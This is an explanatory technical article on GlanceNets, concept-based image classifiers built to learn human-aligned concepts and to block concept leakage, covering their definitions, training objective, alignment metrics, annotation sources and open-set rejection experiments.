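# GlanceNets: concept-based models built to learn interpretable concepts and block concept leakage

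## Concept-based models and what makes a concept interpretable

GlanceNets are image classifiers that first describe an image using a few learned properties, such as shape or hair colour, and then choose a label from that description alone. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) introduced them in *GlanceNets*, a paper for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. All three worked at the University of Trento in Italy, and Marconato was also at the University of Pisa.

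GlanceNets is short for "aliGned LeAk-proof coNCEptual Networks", and the first two words refer to the two problems the design addresses. The first is that the properties a model learns, called concepts, often have no clear meaning to the person reading them. The second is concept leakage, where a concept with a definite intended meaning also carries information about something else. For example, "shape" can also encode a little of the object's position.

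Throughout, "alignment" means that the concepts a model has learned match the ones a person intended. This differs from the word's usual meaning in AI safety, which is about whether an AI system's goals match human ones.

Concepts can resolve ambiguities left by the more common way of explaining an image classifier, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023), a follow-up to the GlanceNets paper, gives the example of a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive". The heat map highlights the car but doesn't show whether the classifier responded to it being a car, being red or being sporty, so a user can't tell how the classifier would treat a red van. An explanation in terms of concepts would settle that, provided the concepts mean what their names suggest.

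### From concepts to a label

A concept-based model computes human-nameable concepts from an input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The first half is usually a deep neural network, as opaque as any other. It turns an image into a short list of activations z(1), …, z(k), one number per concept, each giving the degree to which that concept is present. The second half is simple enough to follow by hand. For each possible label y, the model multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results:

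score(y) = w(y,1) · z(1) + w(y,2) · z(2) + … + w(y,k) · z(k)

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities sum to one.

Take a model with two concepts, stripes and mane, and two labels, zebra and horse. For some photograph the network gives stripes an activation of 0.9 and mane 0.2. The zebra weights are 2 for stripes and 1 for mane; the horse weights are −1 and 2. Then:

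- zebra: 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0
- horse: −1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.5

Since e to the power 2.0 is about 7.39 and e to the power −0.5 is about 0.61, the probability of zebra is 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.61), or about 0.92.

The explanation for this prediction is the list of weights and activations. A user can see that stripes contributed 1.8 of the 2.0 points for zebra and that the mane hardly mattered. The list is also faithful to the score, because the weights and activations fully determine it. Two photographs with the same activations get the same scores, however much they differ otherwise. Explanations extracted from an ordinary network after training lack this guarantee, because they reconstruct what the network did and can be wrong.

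But faithfulness only covers the arithmetic from concepts to score, not whether the activation named "stripes" responds to stripes. Suppose all the zebras in the training photographs stood on dry grassland and all the horses in green paddocks, and the network learned to raise "stripes" whenever it detects dry grass. A brown horse on dry grass gets stripes 0.9 and mane 0.2, and the model outputs zebra with probability 0.92. The explanation, "zebra, because of the stripes", describes the calculation correctly but is wrong about the picture.

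### How earlier models tried to give concepts a meaning

High accuracy on the labels doesn't make a model's concepts meaningful. Suppose we replace the two concepts in the zebra model with their sum (1.1 for the photograph above) and their difference (0.7). With zebra weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and horse weights of 0.5 and −1.5, the scores are again 2.0 and −0.5. The two models' scores would also match on every other photograph, so the second model is exactly as accurate as the first, yet neither of its concepts has a sensible name. Marconato and colleagues cite a related general result that no method can guarantee, from unlabelled data alone, that a network separates the underlying properties of its images. Training therefore needs something more to encourage meaningful concepts, and earlier models differed in what they tried.

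One candidate was sparsity, which means describing each input with only a few active concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built a model whose concepts come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. A sparsity penalty pushed the concepts not to overlap, but it did not favour features that people have words for. To find out what a concept meant, they looked at the training images that activated it most. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to go with diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. This reading is plausible, but people chose it afterwards from a handful of examples, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described this step as "more subjective" than the rest.

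A related approach, orthogonality, forces the concepts to be uncorrelated so that each carries information the others lack. The GlanceNets paper's example is concept whitening, from *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020). Marconato and colleagues object that neither sparsity nor orthogonality alone can stop a model from picking up features with no human meaning. This is right about orthogonality, since the sum and difference above could well be uncorrelated, but it is a little unfair to concept whitening, which also uses labelled examples. After decorrelating the activations in a layer, the method rotates the axes so that example images collected for each concept, such as airplanes, score high on that concept's own axis.

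Even then, an axis can represent something simpler than the concept it is named after. Chen and colleagues found that in the early layers of a network, the "airplane" axis tracked white or grey objects on a blue background. As they note, this is a useful discovery about what those layers can represent. But a user who relied on the axis's name would mistake a white kite against a blue sky for an airplane.

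Prototype models instead tie each concept to a training image or part of one, in the hope that people will find examples easier to understand than abstractions. But the model compares images in its internal representation space, where two images can be close without looking similar to a person. A prototype that appears to show a bird's wing may respond to an arbitrary combination of wing and background if that improves accuracy.

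The remaining, more direct approach is concept supervision, which means annotating training images with the true values of the concepts and training the network to reproduce them. Models built this way are called concept bottleneck models. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes supervision as still the usual way to match their concepts to the meaning a person intended. Marconato and colleagues grant that, in theory, the learned concepts should match the true ones given enough unbiased annotations and a large enough network. But leakage can still occur, because a concept can agree with its annotations on every training image and also carry extra information. In one experiment that they cite, concepts trained with full supervision to recognise only the digits 4 and 5 still helped to sort the other digits into odd and even.

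### The 2022 definition

Marconato and colleagues thought these strategies all pursued interpretability without clearly defining it. In their own account, a learned representation is interpretable only if a model and its user can communicate by exchanging symbols through it. This requires each symbol to have the same meaning, or a similar enough one, for both.

Nobody can observe a user's meanings directly, so the definition uses generative factors as a proxy. These are the underlying properties that determine what an image looks like. In dSprites, a collection of synthetic images of small white shapes, they include the shape and its position. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, they include hair colour and nose size. Many other factors behind a photograph have no everyday name. Marconato and colleagues assume only that some of the factors are interpretable to the user,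 and they call this a critical assumption.

They also assume that the factors don't affect one another, though the factors may be correlated. For example, a data set might contain mostly red squares and blue circles because of how someone assembled it, but changing a square's color does not change its shape.

The factors produce an image, and the network computes concept activations from it. Together, these steps define a map from the factors to the learned concepts. The concepts are aligned to the interpretable factors if this map meets two conditions.

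- **Disentanglement.** Each concept depends on one factor only. Fixing that factor fixes the concept, whatever values the other factors take.
- **Monotonicity.** As the factor increases, the concept either always rises or always falls.

Two made-up faces can show how the conditions work. Hair colour runs from 0 (blond) to 1 (black), and nose size runs from 0 (small) to 1 (large). Face A has light hair (0.2) and a large nose (0.8). Face B has dark hair (0.8) and a small nose (0.2).

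A model that outputs ten times the nose size first and a hundred times the hair value second gives A the pair (8, 20) and B the pair (2, 80). It has swapped the order of the factors and changed their units, but it still passes. A user can quickly learn which number is which and then read both. Reversing a scale would also be harmless, since the user can still work out how large a nose is from a concept that falls steadily as noses get larger.

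Suppose instead that one concept is the sum of the hair value and the nose size, which equals 1.0 for both faces. Such a concept breaks the first condition, and a user would struggle to say what it stands for.

The second condition rules out a subtler failure. Suppose a concept is the squared distance of the nose size from 0.5. It depends on nose size alone, so it is perfectly disentangled, but it takes the value 0.09 for both the large nose and the small one. A user who called it "nose size" would be wrong about half the faces. Worse still, a concept could depend only on nose size yet give unrelated values to neighbouring sizes. Alignment is therefore strictly stronger than disentanglement, the property that a good deal of earlier research relied on for interpretability.

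Both conditions are conservative. Marconato and colleagues allow that some mixtures are harmless. For example, rotating a pair of map coordinates makes each new coordinate a blend of the two old ones, but the new coordinate system is still intuitive. They also say that the second condition may be relaxed for some applications. Ruling out mixtures in general ensures that meaning is preserved, but it also rejects some representations that people could have understood.

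The definition deliberately allows any number of concepts to track the same factor. For example, a model could encode a metal bar's temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. This is redundant, but each copy depends only on temperature and rises with it, so a user can trace both back to the same source. Interpretability would suffer if a single concept depended on several factors.

The formal statement from 2022 does not quite fit this, because it maps each factor to a single concept. The 2023 paper instead maps each concept to exactly one factor. Every interpretable factor has at least one concept mapped to it and may have several. The later version also allows for noise, so a concept need only rise or fall steadily on average.

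### From the world's factors to a person's vocabulary

The larger change in 2023 was to what concepts should be aligned with. Marconato and colleagues now argued that generative factors are the wrong target, because whether a concept is interpretable depends on who is interpreting it. A doctor may need the notion "intraepithelial" in an explanation that the patient couldn't understand. What causes an image can also differ from what a person sees in it. A colour-blind observer can't distinguish some wavelengths that helped to produce the picture, and most people can see that an apple is red without understanding the biological processes that make it look ripe.

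In the revised account, the machine maps an image to learned concepts, and a person maps the same image to their own concepts, which depend on their training, background and task. Alignment is then a relation between these two sets of concepts. The same two conditions apply, with the person's concepts in place of the generative factors.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues had already made part of this argument in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (2021). They pointed out that annotators rarely know the true generative process, so they record their own perception of it. If that is right, a model trained on human annotations is already learning somebody's vocabulary, and the 2022 definition was in practice closer to human perception than it looked. But that vocabulary may not be the user's. Annotations usually come from existing data sets, where a familiar name may stand for something other than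 what a particular expert means by it.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the new definition with a game of name transfer. A person has a row of knobs, one for each of their own concepts, and a display of the machine's activations. When they turn the "nose size" knob, both the face and the display change. If they can work out which activation corresponds to the knob and how it responds, they can give it the same name. Disentanglement makes the activation easy to identify, since each one responds to a single knob. Monotonicity makes its response easy to interpret. The squared-distance concept from above is not monotonic, so its reading would fall as the nose grew towards medium size and then rise again, and the person could not tell what a given reading meant.

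Some representations fail this element-by-element test even though people can read them well. For example, a sprite 3 units across and 4 units up is also 5 units from the corner at an angle of about 53 degrees. Distance and angle each depend on both original coordinates, so strict disentanglement fails, but anyone who knows polar coordinates can convert between the two. A category such as shape raises a similar problem, because models often spread it over several variables (one for square, one for ellipse, one for heart).

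The block-wise extension handles such cases by sorting concepts into groups and allowing mixing only within a group. The map for each group doesn't have to be monotonic, but it must be reversible and simulatable, meaning that a person can follow it in their head. "Nose shape" and "sky colour" would make a bad group, since a user would have trouble working out how the model had blended them. Some reversible distortions of position would also be too hard to follow. The definition is not purely mathematical, because what counts as too hard depends on the person. In the preprint, Marconato and colleagues suggested that user studies could be used to decide this.

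In other vocabularies, one concept affects another. Heating a metal bar changes its colour, and a person would hesitate to call a machine's concept "temperature" if the machine's colour concept did not change when it was turned up. Block-wise alignment is enough when the bar itself is heated, because the change shows up in the image and from there in both concepts. But if someone edits the machine's temperature value directly, and the machine has no internal link from temperature to colour, the colour value will not change as the person expects.

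Marconato and colleagues argue that alignment is not sufficient for interpretability, because a person can misread a well-aligned explanation through inattention, confusion or overload. They consider the presentation of information about as important as its content. Perfect alignment isn't necessary either. People can converse without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and small mismatches with a machine should be equally tolerable, up to a limit that depends on the application. Alignment also only has to hold for concepts that come up. A model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a trustworthy concept of "red", but its concept of "blue" matters little.

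Later work has kept the agreement on meaning and added other conditions. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes this agreement the first of its three premises. Another premise is that fixing the concepts should fix the output, which the weighted sum in the zebra example already ensures. The paper also describes a rule with a thousand conditions, which no human could use even if every term were well defined.

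The 2023 paper is theoretical and does not test the name-transfer game with users. Marconato and colleagues knew of no concept-based model other than GlanceNets that explicitly optimised for alignment, but they listed two major downsides: GlanceNets are built to match the generative factors when they should match the user's vocabulary, and they need a moderate number of annotations. They thought that collecting those annotations from the intended user would adapt GlanceNets to that person, as long as the person's concepts vary independently of one another. They concluded that GlanceNets would not be enough for concepts that influence each other, like temperature and colour.

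## How a GlanceNet learns its concepts, and how closely they match the intended ones

Like a concept bottleneck model, a GlanceNet learns its concepts from annotated images. It must also reconstruct each image from the description it produces, and most of its design follows from this requirement.

### An image's path through the network

The encoder, a deep network, first reduces the image to a short list of numbers called latent variables. Some of these are the concepts, one for each property that people have annotated. The others are opaque variables with no intended meaning. They hold details that affect how the image looks but aren't among the concepts, such as the background of a photograph.

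The classifier receives only the concepts and computes the label with the same kind of weighted sum as in the zebra example. The decoder, a second deep network, receives the concepts and the opaque variables and produces an image, which is compared with the original during training. The background can therefore affect the reconstruction, but it can affect the label only if a concept encodes some of it.

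The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary autoencoder gives each image a single value per variable, such as 0.7 for nose size. A VAE's encoder gives a distribution, such as a mean of 0.7 with a spread of 0.1, and the decoder works from a random draw. The decoder may get 0.6 one time and 0.8 the next for the same face, so training pushes neighbouring values to stand for similar images. After training, a GlanceNet should in principle average its predictions over many draws, but Marconato and colleagues use the common shortcut of feeding the means straight to the classifier.

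### The training objective

Training adjusts all the parts together to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the training images:

log p(image | all variables) + λ · log p(label | concepts) − β · KL − γ · concept error

The first term is higher the better the decoder reproduces the image, and the second is higher the more probability the classifier gives to the correct label. (The formula in the paper adds the concept error, but an error only makes sense here with a minus sign.)

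KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for an image is from a reference distribution called the prior. A standard VAE uses one prior for every image, a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero. A GlanceNet has one Gaussian per class and learns their centres. Suppose that, for one variable, the zebra Gaussian has centre 2 and variance 1. If the encoder gives a zebra image mean m and variance v, the penalty is ½ · (v + (m − 2)² − 1 − ln v). With a variance of 0.25, the penalty is 0.44 for a mean of 2.5 and 2.32 for a mean of 4. Images of the same class therefore gather around a common centre, which the model later uses to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

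The concept error applies only to images with annotations. It compares each annotation g, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the activation z after the sigmoid function σ has squeezed it into the same range:

concept error = −[g · ln σ(z) + (1 − g) · ln(1 − σ(z))], summed over the concepts

For the face with a hair value of 0.8, the error is lowest when σ(z) is also 0.8, at a z of about 1.39. For the face with 0.2, the best z is about −1.39. If training succeeded perfectly, each concept would depend only on its own factor and rise with it, as the definition of alignment requires. With yes-or-no annotations, the error keeps shrinking as z moves further in the right direction, so the annotations don't determine how strongly a concept should activate.

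Marconato and colleagues set both λ and γ to 100 on dSprites, and to 1,000 and 7,000 on their other two data sets. They got the best alignment with β at about 1, its value in a standard VAE, whereas earlier work had raised β to encourage disentanglement. They attribute this difference to the concept supervision in GlanceNets, which those earlier VAEs lacked.

### Why the concepts need labels

This reliance on supervision follows from a theorem that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Any set of independent latent variables can be blended in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the variables or the data. For example, suppose two independent standard Gaussian variables encode horizontal and vertical position. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that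 each blend both positions. The new pair has the same distribution as the old one, and a decoder that first reverses the rotation produces the same images, so no collection of unlabelled images, however large, can show which pair is the intended one.

The theorem still allows a method to succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

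However, even a few labels help a lot. For *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained another 52,000 models with only 100 or 1,000 annotated images each. GlanceNets take their concept error from this study. With 100 labels, using the error in training did better in 70.5% of comparisons than training without labels and using them only to choose the best model. Rounding the annotations to five values, or making a tenth of them random, did little harm.

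On the SmallNORB data set, an encoder trained only on the annotated images, with no decoder, was less disentangled than models that also learned to reconstruct unlabelled images. This supports the GlanceNet design, since models apparently learn something useful from reconstructing unlabelled images. The evidence is empirical, however, and all four data sets in the study were standard disentanglement benchmarks with known factors.

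Marconato and colleagues write that GlanceNets guarantee alignment "under suitable assumptions", but they don't prove a theorem that shows this. They rely on the impossibility result to rule out unsupervised learning, on the few-labels study to show that supervision works, and on other theoretical work in which supervision lets a model recover the true factors. They don't show that a GlanceNet meets the conditions of that theory.

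Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, point out that neither the 2022 paper nor its 2023 successor guarantees that the concepts are correct or specifies how many labels are needed. Their own theorem assumes that another method has already done the hardest step, separating the factors, so that only their order and scale are unknown. A regression on a small labelled sample can then match variables to concepts with high probability, and its error bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In the simplest case, the theorem requires that no two learned variables have a correlation above about 0.07. Real concepts will often exceed that limit, though Fokkema and colleagues got good results in experiments where the separation was imperfect.

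### Scoring alignment

To measure alignment, Marconato and colleagues adapted an existing measure of disentanglement called DCI. They fit a linear regression that predicts each factor from all the concepts, with everything scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and take the size of each weight, ignoring its sign. The appendix to their paper illustrates this with five concepts and three factors:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
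|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Concept 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The score depends on how widely each row spreads its weight. Dividing a row by its total gives the share s(j,i) of concept j's weight that goes to factor i. The spread is the entropy of those shares, with the number of factors n as the base of the logarithm:

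H(j) = −[s(j,1) · logₙ s(j,1) + … + s(j,n) · logₙ s(j,n)]

This is 0 if a concept serves one factor and 1 if it serves all of them equally. Alignment is 1 minus the average spread, where each concept counts in proportion to its share of all the weight in the table. (The main text of the paper divides by column totals instead, which doesn't measure how far a single concept spreads.)

Every row here has a single non-zero entry, so alignment is 1. If the first row were 0.5, 0.5, 0 instead, its spread would be log₃ 2, or 0.63, and its weight would be 1 out of the table's total of 3.4. Alignment would fall to 1 − 0.63/3.4, or about 0.81.

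Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, so it drops when several concepts share a factor. Here, concepts 1 and 4 share factor 1, and concepts 3 and 5 share factor 2, which lowers completeness to about 0.80. The definition of alignment allows such duplicates, so this drop doesn't count against a model.

A third score, explicitness, measures how well the regression predicts the factors. It equals 1 minus 6 times the mean squared error, so that random guessing between 0 and 1, which has an average squared error of 1/6, scores 0. This baseline is easy to beat, since always predicting 0.5 for a factor spread evenly over the range gives an error of 1/12 and an explicitness of 0.5 without using the image.

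Alignment and explicitness should be read together because each can miss a problem that the other reveals. If a model's two concepts are the sum and the difference of two factors, a regression can recover both factors perfectly, so explicitness is 1. But the regression uses each concept equally for both factors, so alignment is 0. Now suppose a concept encodes the squared distance of nose size from 0.5. When noses of all sizes are equally common, a linear regression can't use this concept to predict nose size. It therefore gives the concept almost no weight, so the concept hardly lowers the alignment score and only explicitness would reveal the problem.

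The regression also misses some relations that the definition accepts. A concept equal to the tenth power of its factor rises whenever the factor does, so it is perfectly aligned. But a straight line fits it poorly, and for an evenly spread factor explicitness is only about 0.72. If the factors are correlated, the regression may also use other concepts to improve the fit, which lowers the alignment score too. Marconato and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2023 and recommended measuring the two conditions separately. They proposed checking the first by testing how each concept changes when the factors change, and the second with a rank correlation.

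### The comparison with concept bottleneck models

For the main experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained GlanceNets and concept bottleneck models on dSprites, CelebA and MPI3D, a set of images of coloured objects held by a robotic arm. They annotated five different shares of the training images, from 1% to 100%, which gives 15 comparisons across the three datasets. Both kinds of model had the same encoder, classifier and number of latent variables, and both learned concepts and labels at the same time.

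The labels were artificial. For dSprites, a random linear rule generated them from the numerical factors. For MPI3D and CelebA, an algorithm sorted the images by their annotated factors into ten and four groups respectively, and each image's group served as its label. The annotated concepts therefore contained everything needed to predict the label, which is rarely true of a real task.

GlanceNets had higher alignment in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and their label accuracy was comparable in 14. The gap in alignment reached 15% on dSprites and was never below 8% on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8% with full supervision, and GlanceNets were still ahead with 50% and 25% supervision. With 10%, they scored slightly worse than the baseline. With 1%, both models had very low explicitness, so their alignment scores mean little.

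Even one per cent of the dSprites training set is nearly 6,000 annotated images, far more than the 100 that were enough in the few-labels study, so high alignment at that level is unsurprising. One per cent of the CelebA images is roughly 1,000 photographs, which wasn't enough for high alignment. Faces vary in many ways that the annotations don't record, whereas dSprites and MPI3D contain practically every combination of their factors.

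The advantage is large and consistent on the two synthetic data sets but less certain on CelebA. Marconato and colleagues repeated the runs with seven random seeds only on CelebA, because the outcomes varied noticeably there. They also used only 10 of its 40 annotated attributes, chosen because concept bottleneck models fit them well. This selection favours the baseline, if anything, but it leaves the harder attributes untested. To compute the score, they merged the hair attributes into one and used a different kind of regression for the rest, so the CelebA figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

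The main runs also left out the opaque variables, because the models had exactly as many latent variables as annotated factors. On CelebA, the decoder had to rebuild a whole face from ten numbers meant to record things like glasses and a smile, which encourages the model to encode pose and background in those numbers as well. Additional CelebA runs with 20 or 40 variables, of which only 10 had supervision, improved alignment. This suggests that the opaque variables help, although the 40-variable version also had an extra penalty against dependence between variables. None of the alignment runs removed the decoder or the class-based prior on its own, so it isn't clear which part of a GlanceNet produces the gain.

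It is also hard to tell what the gain would mean to a user. On CelebA the two kinds of model predicted the annotations almost equally well, so someone who only checked whether "eyeglasses" was on or off would get much the same answers from either. The models differ in how cleanly their activations track the factors, and Marconato and colleagues didn't test whether people notice or benefit from that difference.

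### Where the annotations could come from

Annotation remains the main burden. GlanceNets can learn from less supervision than full annotation, such as partly annotated images, or pairs and groups of related images, but the 2022 experiments didn't try this. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues considered who could supply the annotations. Crowd workers can't supply them for tasks that need expertise, like medical diagnosis. Online resources and language models might omit a concept or mix several people's meanings of it. The researchers suggested training on generic annotations first and then adjusting the model with a few from the intended user, or asking that user only about the least aligned concepts. How to find those concepts without annotating everything was an open question.

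Since then, many researchers have turned to vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text and can be used to label whether a property appears in a picture. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), including all three GlanceNets authors, compared the labels from three such models with existing expert annotations. The figures below give precision (the share of reported concepts that were present) and then recall (the share of present concepts that the model reported), both averaged over concepts.

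| Labelling model | Shapes3D (synthetic objects) | CelebA (faces) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The poor results on plain coloured shapes seem odd, since every model's training data must have included colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the images' artificial look caused the poor results.

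Concept models trained on such labels inherited the errors. On CelebA, they predicted the final label at least as well as a model trained on expert annotations, but their disentanglement scores were between 0.21 and 0.39, against 0.74. (These scores come from a non-linear version of DCI, so they aren't comparable with the GlanceNets figures.) On CUB, the model trained on Grounding DINO's much better labels scored 0.60, against 0.75 with expert annotations. The study did not include GlanceNets, but GlanceNets' concept error depends on annotations in the same way. Debole and colleagues concluded that the models that produced the labels were not yet an accurate substitute for experts, and noted that larger ones might do better but would need more computing power.

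It is hard to say how good automatic labels have become since then, partly because the human labels they are compared with are imperfect. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that a multimodal language model agreed with CUB's human annotations 74% of the time when it saw one image at a time, and 69% when it saw a grid of images. CUB's annotations are known to be very noisy, so some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes.

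Accuracy on the final label can't show whether a model has learned the intended concepts either. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examined models that compute concepts from image features with one linear layer and the label from the concepts with another. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the concepts in between need not constrain the prediction. These models scored above 85% on a 100-class image task even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concepts, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but this change still doesn't check that each concept means what its name suggests.

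A compromise is to combine expert annotations with a vision-language model. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate a small part of the data and used the vision-language model only to judge which images are similar. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates the concepts in a new image from those in similar annotated images, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. With as little as 1% of the data annotated, the concepts were more accurate than those from vision-language labels alone, and the uncertainty estimates helped to choose which concepts to annotate next. However, greater accuracy does not necessarily improve alignment, as the CelebA comparison between GlanceNets and concept bottleneck models had already shown.

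## How a GlanceNet detects and rejects unfamiliar inputs

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran the odd-or-even experiment mentioned earlier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s, so the right answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. Because the true concept values are the same for every image, it should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time.

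Mahinpei and colleagues trace the leak to the network's use of probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers as outputs. The probability depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for the concept, so two images that are clearly not 4s can still get different values. If a typical 7 gets 0.04 and a typical 0 gets 0.01, for example, a classifier can guess "odd" whenever the value is above 0.02. In the actual data, the "is a 4" output was strongly correlated with the direction in which the images varied most, and an image's position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

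### Leakage as a change of distribution

Marconato and colleagues changed the experiment by training the concepts only on 4s and 5s and testing them on the other eight digits. In their account, leakage occurs when some generative factors vary in the training data while others stay fixed, and the two groups are statistically dependent. Here, the varying factors are being a 4 and being a 5, and the fixed ones are the other digits, which never appear in training. At test time, the other digits vary and the 4s and 5s are absent, so the images come from a different distribution, and an ordinary concept-based model cannot detect the change.

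Marconato and colleagues argue that annotating more 4s and 5s makes leakage worse. In their account, the varying and fixed factors are dependent, so concepts that match the varying factors more closely also reveal more about the fixed ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since a perfect "is a 4" concept would be zero for the eight digits other than 4 and 5 and reveal nothing about which of them are odd. A simpler explanation is that annotations on 4s and 5s constrain the activations only for those digits. The network can fit the annotations perfectly and still give a 3 or an 8 almost any value, and that value will usually depend on the digit's shape.

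The account doesn't cover the original demonstration of leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained and tested on the same eight digits, so leakage can occur without any change of distribution, when there are no unfamiliar inputs to detect.

### The two checks

GlanceNets use open-set recognition, which means detecting at test time that an input belongs to none of the kinds seen in training. They adapt a method from *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2020). After training, the researchers run all the training images through the model again and use the results to set two kinds of threshold.

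- **Reconstruction error.** This is the squared difference between an image and the decoder's copy of it. The threshold is the value that 95% of the training images stay within.
- **Distance from a prototype.** Each class has a prototype, the centre of the Gaussian that the model learned for it. Around each prototype the researchers place a sphere just large enough to hold the encodings of 95% of that class's training images.

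The model accepts a new input only if its reconstruction error is below the threshold and its encoding falls inside at least one sphere.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the rule with a model trained on 4s and 5s, which rejects a 3 because it is too far from the prototypes and an 8 because its reconstruction error is too high. The numbers below are made up. The prototypes are at (3, −3) for 4 and (−3, 3) for 5, the sphere around each has a radius of 1.5, and the error threshold is 40.

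| Input | Encoding | Distance to "4" | Distance to "5" | Reconstruction error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 | (2.5, −2.2) | 0.94 | 7.57 | 25 | Accepted |
| A 3 | (0.5, 0.2) | 4.06 | 4.48 | 35 | Refused |
| An 8 | (−2.6, 2.5) | 7.85 | 0.64 | 70 | Refused |

Distance alone isn't enough to reject the 8, because very different images can have similar encodings, and this one's is close to the prototype for 5. The decoder therefore produces something like a 5, which is a poor copy of an 8.

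Each check rejects 5% of the training images, so the model accepts between 90% and 95% of them, depending on how many images fail both checks. It may reject a somewhat larger share of new images of a familiar kind, because the network was fitted to the same images that set the thresholds. The thresholds are set without any unfamiliar images, so how many of those the model will accept is unknown in advance.

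The distance check is simpler than the one it replaces. Sun and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the encodings of each class's correctly classified training images and reject an input that is too improbable under every Gaussian. Their check accounts for a class being more spread out in some directions than in others, while the distance check uses the same radius in every direction.

### The leakage tests

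Marconato and colleagues compared three models: a concept bottleneck model, a GlanceNet without the rejection step, and a full GlanceNet. In the digit test, all three learned their concepts from 4s and 5s with full supervision. The researchers then trained a separate linear classifier to tell whether the other digits were odd or even from their two concept activations. They used this classifier to measure how much information about the unfamiliar digits could be extracted from the concepts.

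The GlanceNets paper defines leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. It assigns a random label to each image that the full GlanceNet rejects.

The second test used dSprites, the collection of small white shapes. During training, the shapes varied in form, size and rotation but stayed close to the centre of the image. The classifier then had to predict from the learned concepts whether a shape was near the bottom-left or the top-right corner, although none of the concepts was meant to encode position.

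| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| Full GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

A leakage of 28% corresponds to 64% accuracy, and a leakage of 98% corresponds to 99% accuracy. The full GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits and almost all of the off-centre shapes.

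Marconato and colleagues describe the 28% as consistent with the 2021 result, but that result's 69% accuracy would be 38% on their scale. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments used different training images and the earlier one had a more flexible classifier.

The dSprites result counts against the claim that leakage requires dependent factors. The collection contains every combination of shape, size, rotation and position, so position is independent of the other factors, yet leakage was much higher than on the digits. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues gave an explanation that fits better and requires only a change of distribution. An encoder trained on centred shapes is unlikely to separate the factors for shapes near the edge, which are far from anything in its training data. For example, training did not require it to give a heart in the corner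 the same activations as a heart in the middle.

### Refusal without removal

The fall from 30% to 2% might suggest that the full GlanceNet has cleaner concepts, but the two versions differ only in the rejection step. A random label is right half the time, so refused images add nothing to the leakage score, whatever their encodings contain:

total leakage = share of images accepted × leakage among accepted images

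If the accepted 15% of digits had still leaked at 30%, total leakage would have been 0.15 × 30%, or 4.5%. Rejecting the other 85% would then explain 25.5 of the 28 points by which leakage fell. The reported total of 2% implies that the accepted digits leaked at about 13%, perhaps because their encodings all lie close to a prototype and so differ less from one another.

The evidence from dSprites is more direct. Plots in the paper's appendix show that the GlanceNet's encodings still separate the two groups of shapes well, which Marconato and colleagues describe as a sign of substantial leakage. The concepts still contained information about position, but the model rejected almost all the shapes because they failed the reconstruction check. The decoder had presumably learned to draw shapes only in the centre.

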